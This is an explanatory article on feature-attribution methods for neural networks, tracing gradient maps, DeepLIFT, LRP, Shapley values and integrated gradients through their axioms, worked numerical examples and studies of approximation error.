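# Integrated gradients, other gradient-based attribution methods and Shapley values: how they work and how they were tested

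## Gradient maps and Shapley values before integrated gradients

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its contribution to the prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the chemical groups in a molecule. Developers use the numbers to find faults in a model, and doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic network to its recommendation. When the input is an image, the numbers form a second image of the same size, called a saliency map.

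Most attribution methods developed from one of two ideas. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes it for all features. The other is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method that averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs, is related to both ideas, each of which already had its own literature.

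### The attribution problem

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution for a network that computes a function F of an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). An attribution of the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input x′, is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x).

An example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, is small enough to do by hand. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

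C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs only the coefficients, and should choose the second investment. Now suppose that the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, so that C = $115,000, and wants to know where this capital came from. The first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, so the first now ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution and the dollar contributions a global one.

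The dollar amounts depend on a comparison with a person who invested nothing. If the comparison is instead with someone who put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, and whose capital comes to $99,750, the first investment explains $5,250 of the $15,250 difference and the second explains $10,000. Neither baseline is a mistake, but they lead to opposite rankings, so an attribution is ambiguous unless its baseline is stated. Sundararajan and colleagues base the need for a baseline on how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by considering what would have happened without the cause. A network has no way to mark a pixel as absent, so a neutral input has to represent absence. For object recognition, they propose a black image.

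Once the baseline is fixed, it is obvious how to divide a linear model's prediction among the features, but not a deep network's, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. In their survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that there is one unknown per feature and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many attribution vectors fit. Each method needs some further principle to pick one.

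### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used the gradient to explain a classifier's individual predictions. For a classifier that outputs the probability p(x) of the positive class, the explanation vector at an input x₀ is ∇p(x₀), which has one partial derivative per feature. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and the entry's magnitude gives the strength of the effect.

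They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, with counts of 142 molecular substructures as features, and ranked the substructures by their mean gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that toxicologists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five that detoxify ranked near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The vectors also showed that epoxide groups raised the predicted risk in most compounds but not in steroids, an exception that toxicologists had described in 1983. These results are encouraging, but they test the model and the explanation together, so if the ranking had looked wrong, nobody could have told which of the two was at fault.

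Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. If the score of a class were a linear function of the image, wᵀI + b, the magnitude of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score near a given image I₀ by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score at I₀. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or for a colour image the largest absolute value among the three channels. They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned from image labels alone, without object locations.

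The absolute value throws away the sign, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. The gradient also leaves out how much of the feature the input contains, which is what separated the coefficients from the dollar amounts in the investment example. Gradient times input keeps the sign and puts the amount back:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpreted this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. For the investment model, the products are exactly $105,000 and $10,000. The formula has no x′, but its baseline is zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje noted in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

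### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Most image networks of the period used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), as their non-linear element. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, sends a signal R from the output down through the layers. At each ReLU, the signal passes if the unit's input z was positive on the forward pass and stops otherwise. Two visualisation methods use a different rule at the ReLU.

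Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to reconstruct the input pattern that had excited a given unit. Since activations are never negative after a ReLU, they reasoned that a valid reconstruction should not be negative either, and they put the backward signal itself through a ReLU. In their method, deconvolution, R passes only if R is positive, whatever z was. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the procedure otherwise amounts to computing a gradient. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then applied both conditions at once and named the result guided backpropagation. Four made-up cases show the difference:

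| z on the forward pass | Signal R from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues built a network without pooling layers. Deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers, but guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures. They acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that because guided backpropagation discards negative signals, a feature that counts against the output may not show up at all. From 2018 on, tests that randomise a network's weights raised a more serious doubt about whether the sharp pictures depend much on what the network has learned.

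### Saturation

The plain gradient has a defect of its own, and a network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with the baseline x′ = 0. The function starts at f(0) = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the output has risen from 0 to 1. There is only one feature, so it must be responsible for the whole rise, yet the derivative at x = 2 is zero. Gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0, and guided backpropagation gives zero as well. The function has saturated, and a derivative taken at the input holds no trace of the climb that came before.

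Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered a version of this problem in 2009. Their explanation vector vanishes at the centre of a cluster, where the class probability peaks. They suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify the direction that matters but not its sign, and acknowledged that these also fail in a completely flat region.

Occlusion avoids derivatives by removing features and measuring how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and with a ball still in view the classifier switched to "tennis ball". The method needs one forward pass for each position of the square, and it fails when either of two features is enough to saturate the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a two-input network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)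 with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero leaves y at 1, so removing them one at a time gives each an importance of zero, although setting both to zero would lower y to 0.

The problem also occurs outside toy functions. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. This is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs, because it is a single plot from the inventors of the competing method.

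### Four further methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Let zⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢxᵢ be the amount that unit i feeds into unit j of the next layer, and let zⱼ be the sum of these amounts plus the bias of j, the constant that the unit adds to its input. Under the most studied rule, the ε-rule, unit i receives the relevance

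rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · rⱼ

so that each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below supplied. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

DeepLIFT runs both the input and the baseline through the network and works with the differences in each unit's activation. At a non-linear unit, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) again, with x = 2 and baseline 0. The input of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and the attribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the full rise in f from 0 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues designed the method so that the contributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property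 is now usually called completeness.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016) applies only to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image and produce one map of activations per filter. It takes the maps A₁, …, A_K of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of each map to obtain a weight ωₖ, and computes ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ). The resulting heat map is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the combined method therefore misses negative evidence, as guided backpropagation does.

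Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 to reduce the speckled look of gradient maps. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. Wang and colleagues class such averaging as post-processing because it works on top of almost any gradient method.

### When different methods give the same answer

These procedures look unlike one another on paper, but Ancona and colleagues proved that some of them are close relatives or even identical. They rewrote each as the input, or the input minus the baseline, multiplied by a modified gradient. The modification consists in replacing the slope f′(z) of every non-linear unit by some other quantity g(z):

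| Method | g(z) |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) |
| LRP, ε-rule | f(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄), where z̄ is the value under the baseline |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope: both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP with the ε-rule therefore equals gradient times input in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the biases are included in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues had shown much the same in 2016. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, then z̄ is zero at every unit, the DeepLIFT ratio becomes f(z)/z, and LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all return the same vector.

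DeepLIFT avoids the flat regions where the gradient is zero, as the example showed. LRP's ε-rule can't do this in a ReLU network, because there it is equivalent to gradient times input. For f at x = 2, it assigns the whole output to the bias and none to x. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless credit both methods with avoiding these regions.

With other non-linear units, the methods give different results. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so f(z)/z becomes very large for small z. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its attributions on a few features and produced nothing meaningful. DeepLIFT loses completeness, the property its inventors designed it to have, in networks that multiply signals together. These include networks with LSTM units, a common design for text at the time.

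### The Shapley value

All the gradient methods start from one input, or from one input and one baseline. The Shapley value uses every combination of present and absent features. In its original setting there are n players, and v(S) is the amount that a coalition S of players can earn, with v(∅) = 0. To apply it to a model, let the features be the players, and let v(S) be the output when the features in S keep their values and the others take their baseline values, minus the output at the baseline. The share of player i is

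φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S are in the room when i arrives. This happens in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average amount that i adds on arrival, over all orders.

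The saturated two-input network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) is a good two-player example. Let i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 0.5, with zero as the baseline. The first input alone raises the output to 1, and the second alone raises it to 0.5. Together they raise it only to 1.

| Order of arrival | Added by i₁ | Added by i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁, then i₂ | 1 | 0 |
| i₂, then i₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

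The gradient at this point is zero for both inputs. Removing one input at a time gives attributions of 0.5 and 0, which add up to only half of the output, while the Shapley values add up to all of it.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, which textbooks now usually state as four. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v of the full group, which for a model is completeness. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same share. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires each player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's shares in the two games, a property the attribution literature calls linearity when it is applied to models. The theorem is about games, so applying it to a model requires first deciding what it means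 for a feature to be absent.

The formula is hard to compute exactly because each feature is either present or absent, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions and thirty give more than a billion. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of coalitions then has 3,011 digits. The n! orders of arrival are even more numerous, but they pass through the same 2ⁿ coalitions repeatedly. There is no general shortcut to the exact answer, because an arbitrary function can take any value at any coalition and every value has a nonzero weight in the formula, so leaving one out could change the result. Some models have a structure that makes the exact answer easy to compute. In a linear model, for example, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline.

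For deep networks, Shapley values therefore have to be approximated. One way is to sample a few random orders, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes n calls to the network, or 10,000 for the small image. In 2016 Lundberg and Lee, who later built the SHAP family of methods on the Shapley value, noticed a faster way. Shrikumar and colleagues took up the idea and present DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, computed in one backward pass. In the two-input example, DeepLIFT gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are 3/4 and 1/4. Both pairs add up to 1 and rank the inputs in the same order.

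## The axioms, formula and computation of integrated gradients, 2017

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so researchers can't check two conflicting methods against them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first tried to compare methods by experiment in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper that already contained integrated gradients. They tested integrated gradients against the plain gradient on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. In one test, they blacked out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, about 10% of the image, in batches of 100 and recorded how far the class score fell. Over 150 images, it fell further with the ranking from integrated gradients. In another test, they measured how much of the attribution lay inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 100 images. Integrated gradients put a larger share there on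 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4%.

Sundararajan and colleagues didn't trust either result. A photograph with thousands of blackened pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score might drop for that reason alone. The box test is based on the assumption that only the object should matter, but a network may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. If an attribution highlights the leaf, the test can't distinguish a faulty method from a network that uses the leaf. They concluded in their 2017 paper that no empirical test they could think of separated the three possible faults: damage from altering the data, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method.

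Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down properties that any attribution should have and looked for a method that satisfied them. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, point out that the 2017 paper justifies the method by axioms, without an empirical study. Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method is too strong, because axioms exclude only the faults that someone anticipated.

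### Sensitivity

The first axiom, Sensitivity(a), requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient breaks this axiom where the function has saturated. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of zero at x = 2, even though its output is 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

GoogLeNet's score flattens in the same way. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random images and multiplied all the pixels of each by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score of the top class levelled off in every case, at about α = 0.2 for most images. In a picture of a reflex camera, the largest gradients at the original image lay to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those regions, the network still classified the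 image as "reflex camera", with a score of 0.9966 instead of 0.9938, so the gradient had highlighted pixels that the classification did not depend on. The usual objection to blacking out pixels has little force here, because the score didn't fall.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation break Sensitivity(a) for another reason, which a network with two inputs can illustrate:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

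Only x₂ changes between the baseline (3, 0) and the input (3, 1), and the output falls from 2 to 1. But x₂ enters with a minus sign, so the backward signal reaching its ReLU is negative. Both methods discard negative signals, so they give x₂ an attribution of zero at every input.

### Implementation invariance

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition does not involve the network's wiring. They add that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so different sets of weights can represent the same function. The random starting point may decide which set training arrives at, and this should not affect the attributions.

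The gradient satisfies the axiom because it is a property of the function alone. DeepLIFT does not. The counterexample in the paper's appendix consists of network A and a second network:

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The two compute the same function. When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. When x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives nothing positive in either network, and both outputs are zero. At the input (3, 1) both outputs are 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both are 0. The ratios that DeepLIFT uses in place of slopes differ between the two networks:

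| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the ReLU that receives x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Ratio at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 3 · 1 · 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −1 · 1 · 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 · 1 · 1 = −1 |

Both columns add up to 1, so completeness holds in each network and gives no warning that anything is wrong.

By the chain rule, the slope of a composite function is the product of the slopes of its parts, so the gradient doesn't depend on how a designer divides the function into layers. DeepLIFT's finite ratios have no such rule in general. They multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate changes cancel, and fail only where several inputs combine. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with an inequality for a single chain, but its two sides are equal as printed. In A, x₁ and x₂ combine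 before the threshold of 1 is applied. Their joint change is 3 − 1 = 2, and the threshold removes half of it, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In B, the threshold applies only to x₁ and reduces its contribution from 3 to 2, while x₂ keeps its full contribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fails on the same pair, but this depends on how LRP treats biases. If the rule's denominators exclude the biases, LRP gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT, (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. If they include the biases, LRP with the ε-rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network and gives (3, −1) for both. That version passes but violates completeness, because its attributions add up to 2 and the output rose by only 1.

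Other LRP rules can fail badly on large networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an experiment with VGG19, an image classifier, in which some regions of the image have no connection to the class score. The experiment adds two neurons that collect the activations from those regions with opposite signs, so they cancel in the next layer and leave the output unchanged. Under the z⁺ rule, LRP then moves nearly all of its attribution to the disconnected regions. Because this network was deliberately constructed, the result does not show how often training produces one like it.

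DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance often makes little practical difference. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially on simple models. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) treats the lack of invariance as a trade-off for speed, and in its experiments on hidden neurons DeepLIFT gave better results than a version of integrated gradients.

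### The formula and completeness

Integrated gradients combines the invariance of the gradient with the sensitivity of methods that use a baseline. It takes the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient over the whole line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The gradient is evaluated at the baseline when α = 0 and at the input when α = 1. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times its change.

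For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and baseline 0, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals the entire rise in the output, even though the gradient at the input is 0.

On networks A and B, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). Both outputs are zero until α = 1/2 and equal 2α − 1 afterwards. The gradient on the second half of the line is (1, −1), so integrated gradients gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT computes one ratio for each unit and multiplies the ratios, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line, where the chain rule is valid, and then averages the products.

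Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line, so that φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes φ(1) − φ(0), and each term on the right becomes one attribution:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

This follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, by which the integral of a gradient along a path equals the difference between the function's values at the path's ends. The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect the result if the line only crosses them at isolated points, which add nothing to an integral.

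Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity(a) because of completeness and the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If only one feature differs from the baseline, this factor is zero for all the others, so completeness requires that the whole change in output be attributed to the one that differs. Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that this is true of integrated gradients but not of attribution methods in general. A complete method could still attribute the change in output to a feature that did not change.

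Completeness also means that the attributions have the same unit as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this useful when the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

### The algorithm

The integral of a deep network rarely has a usable formula, so a program approximates it with a sum over m points. The whole procedure needs only the gradient operation that every deep-learning library provides, and no change to the network:

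1. Choose a baseline x′ that contains no signal and whose score is near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for pictures and all-zero word vectors for text, although this choice later proved contentious.
2. Compute the points x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m. For a black baseline, these are copies of the image at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each point and take the average. The points can go through the network as one batch.
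4. Multiply the average for each feature by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ by more than about 5%, increase m and repeat.

The 2016 paper applies the method to a language model that predicts the next word. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The attributions of the four words were −0.1814, −0.1363, 0.1890 and 0.6609, which add up to 0.5322. The largest attribution was for "more", as an English speaker would expect. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

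Network A at the input (3, 1) shows what happens with too few steps. Its gradient is (1, −1) at the points beyond α = 1/2 and zero at the others, so the average depends on how many of the m points fall in the second half:

| Steps m | Points in the second half | x₁ | x₂ | Sum (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 13 | 1.56 | −0.52 | 1.04 |
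| 101 | 51 | 1.515 | −0.505 | 1.01 |
| Exact | half of the line | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With one step, the gradient is computed only at the input, and because the baseline is zero, the result is gradient times input. Twenty-five steps are enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually bring the sum within 5% of its target. For a translation network, which is highly non-linear, they used 100 to 1,000.

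The check on the sum can miss errors, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the function F = x₁² + 2x₂ − x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), has exact attributions of 1 and 1, but the approximation with a single step gives 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 2, so the check doesn't detect the error. Swain and Singhi (2024) state in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error.

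Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error of the usual approximation by computing integrated gradients exactly. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so they located every kink on the line from baseline to input, took one gradient in each piece and weighted it by the length of the piece. They compared the results with the usual approximation, run with enough steps to satisfy the sum check, on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The approximate attributions were off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average.

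Coming within 5% of the exact attributions took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps on the three networks, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. All three averages lie inside the 2017 range, the first two near its middle and the third near its upper end. The exact method took about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried the trapezoidal rule, which includes both ends of the line and gives each half weight. It lowered the averages to 92, 92 and 223 steps, although it did worse on some images. For the made-up function above, it gives the correct values, 1 and 1, from the two end points alone.

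Larger image networks can need more steps. Swain and Singhi applied the method to Inception V3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the average gap in the sum of the attributions. It was 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and still 7% with 128. Evenly spaced points work poorly for this network because the gradients change fastest at about α = 0.1, where the darkened image becomes recognisable to the network. Placing more points in that region cut the gap at 16 steps to 40% but made almost no difference at 128.

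No single number of steps suits every model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a related integral to pathways inside an image network, where the gap was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest step counts. A calculation on a language model in *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds networks for graph data entirely from polynomial operations, so that the gradient along the line is a polynomial of known degree. With L non-linear blocks, 2^(L−1) well-chosen points then give the integral exactly, apart from rounding, so three blocks need four points. The method cannot be applied to existing networks with ReLUs.

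### Path methods and the two uniqueness claims

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. Let γ(α) be a path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(α) dα

The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to the feature, and the second is the rate at which the feature changes along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues consider monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Every path method is implementation invariant because it uses only gradients, and it is complete by the fundamental theorem for line integrals.

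The choice of path still matters. For F = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), three paths give three answers:

| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ to 1, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ to 1, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the first path, x₁ changes while x₂ is still zero, so the output stays the same and x₁ gets zero attribution. The straight line gives the answer most people would call fair, but it gives the same answer for the function (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which each input contributes independently. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that one number per feature cannot show that a model's output depends on two features together.

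The uniqueness claims also use two of the Shapley axioms, adapted from games to models. Sensitivity(b), the dummy axiom, requires that a feature get zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models.

Sensitivity(b) concerns whether the function depends on an input, not whether the input contains information about the target. An example from Schwarzenberg and Castle shows the difference. The first input of their network is a signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ − x₂)), so it subtracts the noise and recovers the signal. With a signal of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, the input is (0.6, 0.1), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 0.6 and −0.1. Schwarzenberg and Castle count the second number as an error, since x₂ contains no information about the target. But the network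 does use x₂, so an attribution of zero would describe the model wrongly. Their objection holds only if the goal is to find where the information in the data lies.

The first uniqueness claim that Sundararajan and colleagues made in 2017 is that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They took it from a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about cost sharing, the branch of economics that studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its users. Integrated gradients corresponds to a 1974 cost-sharing rule named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley.

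The second claim is that integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if two such features get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In the proof, any other path has a stretch where one feature is further along than another from its baseline value to its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch, so the two features receive unequal attributions. They restrict the claim to single paths because averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is such an average, and it can differ from integrated gradients, for instance on min(x₁, x₂).

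Both claims need further conditions. Lundstrom and colleagues later gave a counterexample to the first, and they cite Lerma and Lucas (2021) for other single paths that satisfy all the axioms.

### What the method revealed in two models

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to W1N2, a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Its inputs describe the molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms. In one molecule, five carbon atoms received exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although their neighbours differed. For example, one was bonded to an oxygen atom and another was not. A chemist would expect such atoms to play different roles.

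This happened because the network had only one convolution layer, too few to combine an atom's features with those of its surroundings. All atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type therefore contributed identically. The network still predicted well, perhaps because an atom's type is a good guide to its likely neighbours, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that a simpler model might do as well. Anyone can confirm the fault from the architecture, so this is stronger evidence than a plausible heat map. But it doesn't favour integrated gradients over other methods, because gradient times input also gives equal attributions to two atoms that enter a function in exactly the same way.

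In a second application, the model sorted questions about tables by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The attributions mostly matched rules written by people, such as "how many" for a number, and suggested new ones, such as "total number". They also exposed a flaw in the model, which treated the name "charles" in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer. Sundararajan and colleagues do not report testing this by substituting another name.

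## Where integrated gradients and Shapley values agree and differ

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that attribute a prediction using the Shapley value, in the same year that integrated gradients was published. The two approaches return identical numbers on some functions but rank the features differently on others. Comparing them is difficult because "the Shapley value of a prediction" can refer to several different quantities.

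### SHAP and its approximations

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. Each feature becomes a switch zᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the explanation is a linear function of the switches:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent. Six earlier methods fit this form, including DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, a 2016 method that switches parts of an input on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper by the same two researchers, had already connected these three to the Shapley value.

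The 2017 paper lists three properties that an explanation of this form should have. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no attribution. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee claim that only the Shapley value has all three properties, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their rule adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds. It has all three properties, yet for x₁·x₂·x₃ with every input at 1, it gives the whole output to x₃, which is added last. The list also needs symmetry, which excludes this rule.

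The Shapley formula needs an output for every combination of present and absent features, but most models can't process an input with missing values. Lundberg and Lee therefore define the output for a set S of present features as a conditional expectation, which is the average prediction over all inputs that have the same values as x on S. This average is hard to estimate, so they offer two optional simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the absent features can take values from the data regardless of the present features. If the model is also linear, the absent features can take their mean values, because the average output then equals the output at the average input. Under both assumptions, SHAP reduces to the Shapley value with the mean input as the baseline.

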